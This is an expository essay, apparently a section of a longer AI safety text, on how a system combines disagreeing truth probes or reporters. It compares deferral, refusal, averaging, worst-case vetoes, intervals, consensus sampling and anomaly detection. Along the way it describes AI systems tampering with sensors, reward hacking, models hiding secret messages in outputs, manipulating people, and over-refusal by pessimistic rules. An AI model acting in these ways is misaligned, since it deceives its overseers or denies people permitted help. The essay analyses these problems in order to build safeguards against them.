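In the first approach, the researchers trained the model itself by reinforcement learning. They trained each of four variants three times, and the differences between variants changed direction from one run to the next. This may be partly because the training rewards each response relative to the average of the model's other responses to the same question. If the model answers every time, a higher $\tau$ lowers every reward by the same amount, which doesn't change the comparison. The penalty directly affects learning only when the model abstains in some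 responses and answers in others.

The second approach left the model unchanged and trained a selector on 8,000 of the model's answers to 2,000 trivia questions, with each answer marked right or wrong. On new trivia questions, the selector did clearly better than a filter based on the model's own confidence. Over two settings of $\tau$, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% while selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

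The researchers then applied the same selector to NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65 for the model's confidence. But 43% of the answers it accepted were wrong, and it scored slightly below a system that never answers. This was partly because the marking counted any answer that didn't match a listed one as wrong. A person reviewed 150 responses and found 40 right answers that had been marked wrong. With those corrections, the selector scored about the same as a system that never answers.

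Both sets consist of factual questions with known answers, yet the cut-offs from one failed on the other. The difference between questions people can answer and questions they can't is surely larger, and without known answers nobody could measure the failure.

### A verdict returns the human-belief answer

Deferral has a more basic problem that better data would not solve. Suppose two candidates remain, the model-belief feature and the human-belief feature. When they agree, the system returns their shared answer, which is what people believe. When they disagree, the system asks a person, who answers with what people believe. Either way, the final answer matches the human-belief feature, and the model-belief feature has no effect on it.

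In the earlier example with 10,000 questions, the model-belief feature was always right and the system raised 275 flags, one for each question that people get wrong. If the system asks people for their opinion on those questions, it gets 275 wrong answers, the same mistakes it would have made without any probes. The designer declined to choose between the candidates, but deferring to people gives the same answers as choosing the human-belief feature, and the reviewers must also be paid.

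The person who answers flagged questions need not be the typical person whose beliefs the feature represents. In the earlier example, laypeople are wrong on 20% of questions and specialists on 8%. If the surviving candidates are the truth and lay opinion, the system flags the 20% that laypeople get wrong, and a specialist answers 60% of those correctly. Deferring to the specialist then cuts the error rate from 20% to 8%. It can't cut the rate further, because specialists also get the remaining 8% of questions wrong. The questions for which people most want a truth probe are also ones that specialists get wrong.

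Another reply is that the person can take the flag itself into account. Someone who is sure that one candidate tracks the truth and the other tracks their own belief should reverse their opinion whenever a question is flagged. In the earlier case of specialist questions and an imperfect model, people were right on only one in seven flagged questions, so reversing would give the right answer 86% of the time. But reversing also means choosing a candidate, the one that contradicts people, and assuming that it is the truth feature. If that candidate instead tracks what a misaligned AI system would say, reversing could be disastrous.

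People's verdicts on flagged questions are evidence about the candidates. A candidate that consistently matches them is probably the human-belief feature, and you don't need the true answers to find this out. This is a variant of the test Burns proposed for telling the candidates apart. The system should store the verdicts for this purpose but never treat them as trusted labels, because doing so would eliminate the truth feature, as happened when the vault's owner checked only the screen.

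### Investigation and refusal

Deferral is useful when it leads people to do work that could change their minds, so it helps to distinguish three responses to a flag. A person can give a verdict, which is what they believe now. They can investigate by looking for evidence they don't yet have, such as by opening the vault to check for the diamond. Or the system can refuse to answer, in which case nobody acts as if it had answered, and a plan that depends on the diamond being there does not go ahead.

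A flag is much more useful to an investigator than to someone giving a verdict. Reviewers who looked closely at 275 questions chosen at random from the 10,000 would find seven or eight mistakes, but they would find 275 if they looked at the flagged questions instead, provided that their methods can settle those questions.

Whether an investigation is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. Let $w$ be the chance that people's current belief about a flagged question is wrong, $L$ the loss from a wrong answer and $R$ the loss from refusing. Returning a verdict loses $wL$ on average. An investigation costs $K$ and finds the truth with probability $r$. If it fails, the system can still return the verdict or refuse, whichever is better. The investigation pays for itself when

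$$K < r \cdot \min(wL,\, R)$$

Suppose a wrong answer about a disputed drug dose loses 50 points, people are wrong on 86% of flagged questions, and an investigation succeeds half the time. If refusing loses only 2 points, an investigation is worth at most 1 point, and the system should usually refuse. If the patient can't wait and refusing loses 30 points, an investigation is worth up to 15. The formula assumes that a failed investigation leaves $w$ unchanged, but people who have searched hard and found nothing might reasonably trust their original belief a little more.

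People who are asked to investigate a claim often just give their opinion of it. In an interview with Peterman, *MIT Complexity Theorist*, the computer scientist Ryan Williams describes what happened after he found a proof that any computation taking $T$ steps can run in memory close to $\sqrt{T}$. Since the 1970s, the best known figure had been about $T/\log T$, and many researchers thought that was near the limit. Williams spent a long time looking for a mistake, then asked two trusted colleagues to help find it. One refused to read past the abstract because the result seemed impossible. The other worked on the draft for a long time, did not quite follow it, and began to believe it after reading a footnote. Both presumably started with much the same opinion of the result, but only the colleague who read the draft could have learned that this opinion was wrong.

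### The Exponential Time Hypothesis as a thought experiment

Whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true is a hard question on which these responses can be compared. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999, and most experts believed it, but an AI system refuted it in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of many conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a given value, and the task is to decide whether some assignment meets them all. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis is that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps.

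As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a less important factor,

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The ratio of $\log\log n$ to $\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so for any constant $c$ the algorithm eventually needs fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

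If a truth-probing system had existed in 2024, someone could have asked it whether the hypothesis holds. The system would have raised a flag if the human-belief feature had indicated "yes" and the model-belief feature "no". This example is hypothetical, and nobody has reported such a feature. A model from 2024 may well have had no information beyond what experts had written, in which case both features would have indicated "yes" and the system would not have raised a flag.

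The system could have polled experts. There seems to be no published poll on this hypothesis, but Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, wrote down an opinion at about that time and posted it after the refutation, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Gasarch wrote that the hypothesis was widely believed, and believed it too, mainly because many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. Gasarch had also believed two similar conjectures about the speed of algorithms, both of which AI systems refuted at around the same time. Gasarch was right about a fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture.

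A larger poll would probably have given the same answer with more confidence. Gasarch has surveyed researchers three times on a related open question, whether P equals NP, or roughly whether every problem with solutions that are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) reports that the share answering "no" rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Computational Complexity (2019) puts the last figure at about 80%, and at 99% among those who, in Gasarch's judgement, had thought about the problem a lot. Confidence grew although nobody had settled the question. The experts may still be right, and *Guess Which Way?* also argues that mathematicians correctly guessed the answers to many famous problems before anyone proved them. But that record doesn't help much with a flagged question, because questions are flagged when something contradicts the experts.

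Williams, one of the experts who dissented, disbelieved the strong form of the hypothesis, which puts the time needed for general versions of the puzzle close to $2^n$. Peterman describes Williams's view as a minority opinion. Williams also observes that surprises in this field mostly come from new algorithms. Proofs that a task can't be done quickly usually confirm what people expected. Experts' belief that no fast method exists therefore deserves less weight than their other beliefs, but a poll that only counted votes would have obscured both the dissent and the reasons for it.

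In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes the traditional way to check a new proof, which is to assume it is wrong until it convinces you. As a student, Fortnow spent many hours verifying every step of a handwritten manuscript, but the supervisor wanted the intuition behind it, and there was none to give. Fortnow eventually gave up on fully understanding some famous results and relied on others who had hopefully read them.

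With a Lean proof, the computer checks the steps, and people mainly have to check that the formal statement expresses the claim they care about. Szeider checked this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the statement was correct, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every assignment on any input that would fit in a computer's memory, so the refutation would not have helped someone who had asked about ETH in order to solve real puzzles faster.

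Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false, although he had not verified the proof. Other researchers had already posted simpler proofs, and Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams were to examine the original. Evidence that anyone could check overturned a 27-year-old belief, and most experts did not need to repeat the work.

However, the flag in the thought experiment would have come without a proof. It would have been only a probe reading of "no", and investigators in 2024 would still have had to find an algorithm. Williams had tried for years to refute the strong form and failed, although the attempts led to solutions of other problems. So even a correct flag might have produced nothing conclusive for a long time. Asking the model for a proof would have made more sense than asking experts for their opinion, since people can check a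 proof without trusting the model that wrote it.

Abstaining would also have worked quite well. Theorists were in effect doing this when they proved results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this other problem takes exponential time", which did not commit them to the hypothesis. Those theorems are still correct, but they no longer show that the other problems are hard. Fortnow notes that the problems may be hard anyway.

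### Questions without a proof to check

Most flagged questions are harder to check than a mathematical conjecture. For many research questions, people can offer only judgement, and experts' judgements differ. Suppose, for example, that two experts compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research and agree on which is better in 82% of pairs.

That figure alone doesn't show how often they are right. If the two are equally accurate and err independently, each is right 90% of the time. If they share misconceptions, they could agree just as often but be right much less. A truth feature that contradicted the experts on such a question would raise a flag, but another expert would most likely repeat the majority view. Carrying out both proposals, at least as small pilots, and comparing the results could settle the question. That might take weeks for a single flag, so for most questions of this kind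 the realistic choice is between refusing to answer and accepting a verdict that is already in doubt because of the flag.

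## Averaging, worst-case and interval reports instead of abstaining

When nobody can settle a flagged question, the candidates' probabilities may still be useful for a decision. A system can average them, report the most pessimistic one, or report the whole range.

Suppose three candidates give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 that a plan is safe. Carrying out a safe plan gains 2 points, carrying out an unsafe one loses 3, and doing nothing scores zero, so the plan is worth carrying out if its probability of being safe is at least 0.60. The agreement rule treats a candidate's verdict as "safe" if its probability meets that threshold.

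| Rule | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.68 | carry out the plan |
| Worst case | 0.20 | refuse |
| Interval | 0.20 to 0.95 | open |
| Agreement | flag | wait for an investigation |

The last three rules give clear approval to the same plans, those that every candidate rates at 0.60 or higher. They differ in how they treat the rest. The worst-case rule refuses a plan if any candidate rates it as unsafe, while the agreement rule refuses it if all of them do and flags it if only one does. If people treat every flag as a refusal, these two rules lead to the same actions. Only averaging can approve a plan that one candidate rates as unsafe.

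### When averaging helps

Let $p_1, \dots, p_k$ be the candidates' probabilities and $\bar p$ their average, and let $t$ be 1 if the plan is safe and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$(\bar p - t)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the candidates' typical squared error, and the second is their variance, which measures their disagreement. The average therefore does at least as well as a typical candidate, and it gains more when the candidates disagree more. In the example, if the plan is safe, the typical squared error is 0.22 and the average's is 0.10. If the plan is unsafe, these figures are 0.58 and 0.47. But in the unsafe case the 0.20 candidate alone has a squared error of 0.04, so averaging can be much worse than using the best candidate.

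Afrin and Shihab give the corresponding result for random errors. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, and no judge scores consistently higher than another, the expected disagreement is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

Averaging three judges removes two thirds of the variance if their errors are independent and one third if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The remaining variance includes any error the judges share, which no measure of disagreement can reveal.

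Averaging suits candidates that are noisy measurements of the same quantity, such as the results of several CCS runs that all found the truth feature. The model-belief and human-belief features measure different things, so their average represents neither what the model's information supports nor what people believe.

### Weights bring the choice back

An average also depends on weights, even when nobody chose them deliberately. In the example, the plan goes ahead if the 0.20 candidate has less than about 45% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally. Equal weights give the 0.20 candidate 33%, so the plan goes ahead. If the 0.95 and 0.90 candidates turn out to be duplicates, merging them raises the 0.20 candidate's weight to 50%, which lowers the average to 0.56, and the system refuses the plan.

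The usual way to set weights is to give more to candidates that fit the data better. In Bayesian statistics, a candidate's weight is proportional to its prior weight, set before seeing any data, times the probability it gave to the observed labels. But the surviving candidates fit the trusted labels about equally well, so the labels barely change their relative weights. The weights, even if equal, then mostly reflect a prior guess about which candidate tracks the truth, and abstaining was meant to avoid that guess.

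Another approach is to choose the weights that minimise the variance of the average's error. Afrin and Shihab give a formula for these weights, but it uses the covariances of the candidates' errors, and computing those requires the right answers. If we use a stronger judge's answers instead, the judge's random errors add the same amount to every variance and covariance, so the candidates appear to share an error that is really the judge's. We can remove this effect by using two such judges, measuring the candidates' errors against each one separately, and computing the covariances between the two sets of errors.

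This correction requires the stand-ins' errors to be independent of each other and of the candidates' errors. If both stand-ins are people, they may share misconceptions that the human-belief feature also reproduces. The correction is more credible when one stand-in is something like a proof checker.

### Listening to any reporter that reports tampering

Christiano and colleagues recommend a worst-case rule for the vault problem. They discuss what they would do in practice if someone gave them a powerful AI system with very little time to prepare. They would train many different reporters and treat an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

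1. All the reporters answer well in the situations used for training.
2. If a reporter fails elsewhere, the most likely reason is that it behaves like a human simulator.
3. A human simulator reports tampering only when a person would.
4. So if a reporter reports tampering that a person would not have noticed, it is probably using information that people lack.

People should therefore act on such an alarm even if 19 other reporters report that everything is fine. A majority vote would be a mistake, because human simulators may well be in the majority.

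The argument fails if anyone trains the reporters to raise alarms or to differ from one another, because an alarm could then be a product of that training. It therefore doesn't apply to the heads that DivDis produces, since the method pushes their answers towards independence. The second step of the argument is also only a judgement about what is likely. If training often produced human simulators with random deviations on unfamiliar inputs, as the Alignment Research Center suggested in its discussion of the contest results, many alarms would be uninformative.

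The main advantage is that researchers don't need to know which training method works. They can train some reporters with a penalty for slow computation and others with a penalty for complexity. They can also use labels from people who make different mistakes, and a small set of extremely careful labels. If one of these choices favours the human simulator, that reporter does no harm as long as another one reports the tampering. Christiano and colleagues add that ensuring at least one does may not be much easier than the original problem.

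The worst-case rule also requires people to know which answer is alarming. For a plan, that is "unsafe". For an ordinary question of fact, such as whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, neither answer is more alarming. If the three numbers in the example were probabilities of "yes", the lowest probability of "yes" would be 0.20 and the lowest probability of "no" would be 0.05. Reporting pessimistically would mean rejecting both answers. The agreement rule treats the two answers alike, so it works for these questions.

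### How one bad candidate can veto everything

Under the worst-case rule, a candidate that rates a plan as unsafe whenever people couldn't follow it would veto every plan for which they needed the system's help. This candidate is hard to get rid of because people can label only plans that they understand, so it fits every label. A model could plausibly represent such a simple feature without anyone having trained it to raise alarms. A candidate that rates every plan as unsafe is easier to deal with, because it contradicts the trusted labels and the system discards it.

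The same candidate would flag all these plans under the agreement rule. But flags lead to investigations, and if an investigation shows that a flagged plan was safe, the system can discard the candidate. A system that only refuses plans never gets this evidence, so the candidate's veto is permanent.

If 20 reporters each independently raise a false alarm on 5% of safe plans, requiring two alarms instead of one would lower the share of safe plans that the system refuses from 64% to 26%. But the system would also ignore an alarm raised only by the one honest reporter among 19 human simulators, the case Christiano and colleagues designed the rule for.

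### What happened with reward models

Researchers have tested the worst-case rule more on reward models than on truth probes. As a language model learns to score higher on a reward model, the true quality of its answers first improves and then gets worse, a problem called overoptimization.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. A much larger reward model supplied the training labels and served as the measure of true quality. In one version of the experiment, they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters.

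When the system generated up to 12,500 answers and picked the highest-scoring one, all three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or penalizing variance did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger to eliminate overoptimization, and the larger penalty lowered performance.

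The choice of $\lambda$ in the variance penalty may determine the decision, even though the penalty can look like a compromise between averaging and the worst case. In the example with three candidates, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the result from 0.62 to 0.57, and the plan no longer goes ahead.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less positive about the worst case. Using human preference data, they found that taking the lowest of five models' scores generally worked less well than combining the scores in other ways, although the differences were small. The mean was usually the best method or close to it. In one summarization test, answers chosen by the mean of five separately pretrained reward models beat the original model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. More conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only for smaller reward models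 on that task.

Some errors that the reward models shared had large effects. Training a model to be helpful raised the proportion of its answers containing lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy led to summaries with fewer numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these changes, so using the lowest score would still have rewarded them.

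Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that a reward model trained only on comparisons can add any constant to its scores for a given prompt without changing how it ranks the answers. If each model adds a different constant, the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest constant. They added a training term that keeps the scores centred near zero. Probes need similar calibration, because otherwise a probe whose outputs are too low would determine every worst-case report.

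Later work has reduced the computation that ensembles need and improved the understanding of worst-case methods. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced separate reward models with several small outputs on one shared network, which resembles several probes on one language model. In initial experiments, this worked as well as a full ensemble. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward across an ensemble while training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that choosing pessimistically among several answers can beat picking the highest-scoring one, but the proof assumes a simplified setting that the paper describes as too simple to represent real language models.

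*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training can make reward hacking worse later. "Conservative" there means keeping a model close to a reference model during its initial training, not taking the lowest score from an ensemble, so the result is not evidence against worst-case reports.

### A bound on harm from plausible theories

The plain worst-case rule gives every surviving candidate a veto, however implausible it is. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a version that counts only candidates with enough support from the data. Their candidates are theories of how the world works, and each one gives a probability that an action will cause harm. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person, but the highest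 probability of harm that any member gives is always at least as high as that person's.

To limit the veto, they rank the theories by weight and keep a theory only if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. They call the set of kept theories $I^\alpha$. If the true theory had prior weight $P(i^*)$ and $\alpha < \delta\,P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at all times and for all actions:

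$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

The proof requires the true theory to be among the candidates, as the guarantee for unanimous answers does, but it doesn't require new situations to resemble old ones.

In the example, the three candidates put the probability of harm at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80. Suppose the data give them weights of 50%, 45% and 5%. Setting $\alpha = 0.1$ excludes the last candidate, so the bound on harm is 0.10 and the plan goes ahead. Setting $\alpha = 0.01$ includes it, which raises the bound to 0.80. If the candidates started with equal weights and people want 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 1/60, so a candidate whose weight has fallen to 2% can still block the plan.

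A simpler version uses the single theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. Here the products are 0.025, 0.045 and 0.040, so the system would use the middle candidate, with a 10% probability of harm, and approve the plan. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chosen theory eventually gives a safe upper bound, but only if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Their theorem also doesn't establish how much data is enough.

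They tested these rules in a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards. A reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the game. One of 1,024 possible theories about the rewards is true. With a small $\alpha$, the system rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the system did about as well as a rule that used the weighted average of all the theories, sometimes slightly better or worse.

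This game favours averaging because each reward gives the agent evidence about which theory is true. Trusted labels are much less useful for separating a truth feature from a human-belief feature. Bengio and colleagues discuss a closely analogous case, in which one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether the recording system registers harm. While the recording system works, both theories fit the data equally well, so their relative weights don't change. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are very likely to remain in the set, so the theory about actual harm can still block an action. If tampering with the recording system counts as harm under that theory, the AI system can avoid the first act of tampering.

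The protection may not last beyond that. Once someone tampers with the recording system, the records match the theory about recorded harm, and the theory about actual harm tends to lose weight. The same happens when the vault's owner responds to a flag by looking at the screen.

Excessive caution remains an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. This would discredit such theories for actions the mentor can demonstrate, but not for plans that nobody understands.

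### What to do with an interval

A system can report both the lowest and highest probabilities instead of only the lowest. The theory of imprecise probability treats this range itself as a description of uncertainty. A person with no good reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.8 doesn't have to settle on the average, 0.55.

An interval can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the candidates give probabilities from 0.20 to 0.95 that a plan is safe. Someone who would gain 9 points from a safe plan and lose 1 from an unsafe one needs a probability of only 0.10, so they should go ahead whichever candidate is right. Someone who needs a probability of 0.97 should refuse, because even the highest estimate is too low. Both can decide a question that the system would have flagged, without knowing which candidate is right. Intervals are therefore especially useful when people with different stakes rely on the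 same report.

Reporting every candidate's probability is often better than reporting only the lowest and highest. Suppose the same three candidates rate an alternative plan at 0.97, 0.93 and 0.40, with the same gains and losses. The two plans' intervals overlap heavily, but every candidate rates the alternative as safer. People can then drop the original plan, although they still don't know whether the alternative is better than doing nothing.

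If some disagreement remains, one possible rule is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989. It computes the expected score of each option under every candidate and selects the option with the highest minimum. The original plan scores between −2.0 and 1.75 and doing nothing scores zero, so the rule selects doing nothing. A more careful version of the plan might gain 1 point if it is safe and lose only 0.2 if it isn't. Its lowest expected score, which comes from the 0.20 candidate, is 0.04, so the rule selects this version. Maxmin can therefore select a cautious action where a simple veto would have led to a refusal.

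Maxmin doesn't account for the gains people give up by being cautious. Refusing 100 plans like the original one would avoid an expected loss of 200 points if the 0.20 candidate is right, but give up an expected gain of 175 if the 0.95 candidate is right. The rule depends only on the loss, so it would still require refusing if the possible gain were ten times as large, as long as the worst case remained negative.

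A common objection to intervals is that wide ones give little information. No single outcome could show that "between 20% and 95%" was wrong. The interval also doesn't show how many candidates are near each end, and adding a candidate can widen it but never narrow it.

Defenders can reply that a single number would only hide this ignorance. That seems right, but someone who has to decide gets little more help from an interval report than from a flag if the interval includes the required probability and no option is better under every candidate.

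### Consensus sampling

All the rules so far combine probabilities for a fixed question. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a rule for models that produce whole texts or images. They want to prevent harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. The probabilities can still reveal the message, because the picture is much more likely under the model that hid it than under other models.

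The method, called consensus sampling, takes $k$ models, a number $s$ of models that people assume to be safe, and a limit of $R$ rounds. It doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. In each round, the system does the following:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to this output.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$ values.

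The procedure abstains if it has returned nothing after $R$ rounds. An output that only one model would produce has almost no chance of being accepted when $s$ is well below $k$, while an output to which all the models assign the same probability is always accepted.

Let $U$ be any set of unsafe outputs, and let $p_{(1)}(U), \dots, p_{(s)}(U)$ be the chances that the $s$ safest models produce one of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

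$$P(\text{system returns an output in } U) \le R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(U)$$

In a single round, the chance of returning a particular output is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models assign to it. The chance of returning an unsafe output is therefore no higher than the average over the $s$ safest models, and $R$ rounds multiply the risk by at most $R$. The bound holds for every set $U$ of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define what counts as unsafe.

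The bound is useful only if the safe models almost never produce unsafe outputs. If they do so once in a billion, ten rounds give a risk of at most one in 100 million. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk on this work, Kalai (2025) puts the chance that users can trick current models into harmful answers at perhaps 5%. At that rate, the bound for ten rounds would be 50%, which is hardly any guarantee.

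How often the system abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same output. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the system abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$, where $R$ is the number of rounds. This limit is 35% for 10 rounds and 1% for 44. More rounds therefore make the system abstain less often, but they also weaken the bound on risk.

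In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three image sources hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, while consensus sampling with $s = 2$ never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. But the two sources without hidden numbers were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, because the same answer can be worded in so many ways, and the system might then abstain almost every time.

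Overlap is less of a problem for yes-no questions, where, as Kalai and colleagues note, it is the same as agreement. The table applies one round of their method to the three candidates in the example, treating each as a model that answers "safe" with the given probability.

| Value of $s$ | Returns "safe" | Returns "unsafe" | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| 2 | 55% | 7.5% | 37.5% |
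| 3 | 68% | 32% | 0% |

With $s = 3$, the system draws its answer from the average. With $s = 1$, it gives each answer only as often as the candidate least favourable to that answer would, and it abstains with a probability equal to the range. Varying $s$ therefore moves the system between averaging and the worst case. If the candidates output only 0 or 1, setting $s = 1$ gives the unanimity rule, and the bound on risk becomes the familiar guarantee that the system is never wrong if one candidate is never wrong.

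The veto problem appears here too, because with $s = 1$ a single bad model can force the system to abstain every time. Setting $s = 2$ prevents this when the other two models agree, but the guarantee then depends on having two trustworthy candidates, and a search for truth features may return only one. Extra rounds make the method less cautious on yes-no questions. In the example, with $s = 1$ and many rounds, the system would almost never abstain and would return "safe" 80% of the time.

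### When another rule beats a flag

Averaging is better than flagging when the candidates are noisy readings of one quantity and the effort of investigating outweighs the loss it would prevent. With equal weights, carrying out the plan in the example is worth 0.42 points on average. An investigation that reveals whether the plan is safe would avoid an expected loss of 0.95 points, so it is worth doing only if the effort is worth less than that. If nobody can investigate, a flag amounts to a refusal, which is worth 0 points, so acting on the average is better. This calculation depends on the weights. If the 0.20 candidate is the only one that tracks the truth, carrying out the plan loses 2 points on average.

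The worst-case rule is better when nobody can investigate in time, refusing does little harm, and it is clear which answer is the dangerous one. For example, a system that filters thousands of plans per second can't wait ten minutes for someone to review a flag. It can discard every plan that any reporter rejects, provided that enough plans remain and people occasionally check the discarded ones to see whether one bad reporter is causing most of the rejections.

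An interval is better than a flag when its users face different stakes, or when they can choose among several plans rather than only accept or refuse one. Consensus sampling is better for open-ended outputs, where good answers rarely match word for word, so a rule that required identical answers would nearly always abstain. It needs models whose outputs overlap substantially, and at least $s$ of them must be extremely unlikely to produce the relevant harm.

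## Comparison with anomaly detection and narrow elicitation

Averaging, worst-case reports and intervals all use the same candidates as the agreement rule. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses no candidates and instead checks whether a model produced an output by the same internal mechanism as on trusted data. Like a disagreement flag, it can warn people that something is unusual without giving them the true answer. How useful this warning is depends on how much people need to know.

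### How much people need to know

Christiano and colleagues aim for what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting answers only to questions that people already understand and that have one clear answer for anyone who knows the facts. "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" qualifies. Questions that depend on where to draw a definition, or that require concepts people lack, don't qualify. Christiano and colleagues accept that important events may take place that people can't ask about.

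The main aim is to find out why things look normal. If predicted footage shows people safe and healthy, viewers assume that the AI system met people's needs, they went on with their lives, and working cameras recorded it. But the camera might be filming a screen, the people might be actors, or tiny machines might control their neurons. In these cases, the footage looks normal only because someone has worked to make it look that way. Narrow elicitation has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the alternatives, but it doesn't have to describe what happened instead. "It happened by chance" would be an acceptable answer, as long as the system doesn't report that the ordinary explanation holds.

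Suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece with identical parts while its owner is out of the room. Narrow elicitation can leave open whether it is still the same chair, because that is a matter of definition. But it would be plainly wrong to report that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

A disagreement flag fits this standard well because it indicates that the ordinary explanation may not hold, without specifying what is true instead. However, the system has to test the candidates on the right question. If a thief swaps the diamond for another real one, good candidates will correctly agree that there is a diamond on the pedestal. They would disagree only on a question such as "Is this the diamond that was here yesterday?"

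Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They argue that if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want in the long run to their future selves. They also argue that borderline cases about whether people are safe, or even still alive, would arise only if something had already gone wrong.

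They also sketch how an AI system could choose actions on this basis. A person judges only what happens to them over the next day, and picks the possible future self they would most trust to decide. That future self picks the next one, and so on, until one far along the chain is wise enough to judge the long-term consequences. They assume that keeping people safe in the meantime is fairly easy and that small errors along the chain don't add up to a bad result.

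Subtle manipulation could corrupt this chain. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world picks a ten-second advertisement, and five years later a viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Narrow questions wouldn't reveal this, because the viewer has eaten, slept and come to no harm. They acknowledge that narrow elicitation can't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. Disagreement flags have the same limit, since all the candidate features would correctly agree that the viewer is fed and unharmed.

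Christiano and colleagues propose a tentative remedy that relies on manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it. Before seeing the manipulative advertisement, the viewer has no preference between it and thousands of similar ones. After seeing almost any of the others, they would think a life of making paperclips was a poor outcome, so the one future self who disagrees should count for little. But averaging over possible futures can also mislead. For example, if most possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, the sane future selves would be the outliers. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also favour conditions close to those people are used to, and they regard the idea as a best guess that needs much more work.

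### Testing whether the usual explanation still applies

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano (2022) proposed a way to detect that the ordinary story has failed. For the vault, it has three steps:

1. Collect a trusted dataset of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor keeps forecasting footage of a diamond in these situations.
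3. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new input, test whether the same explanation covers this forecast.

The forecasts follow a very specific pattern that calls for an explanation. Millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it stays the same over time. The predictor forecasts this because training made it match reality, but Christiano wants an explanation of how the network's weights produce the pattern from the inputs.

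If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that each frame resembles the last because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the frames still match, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation doesn't cover this match, so the system raises an alarm.

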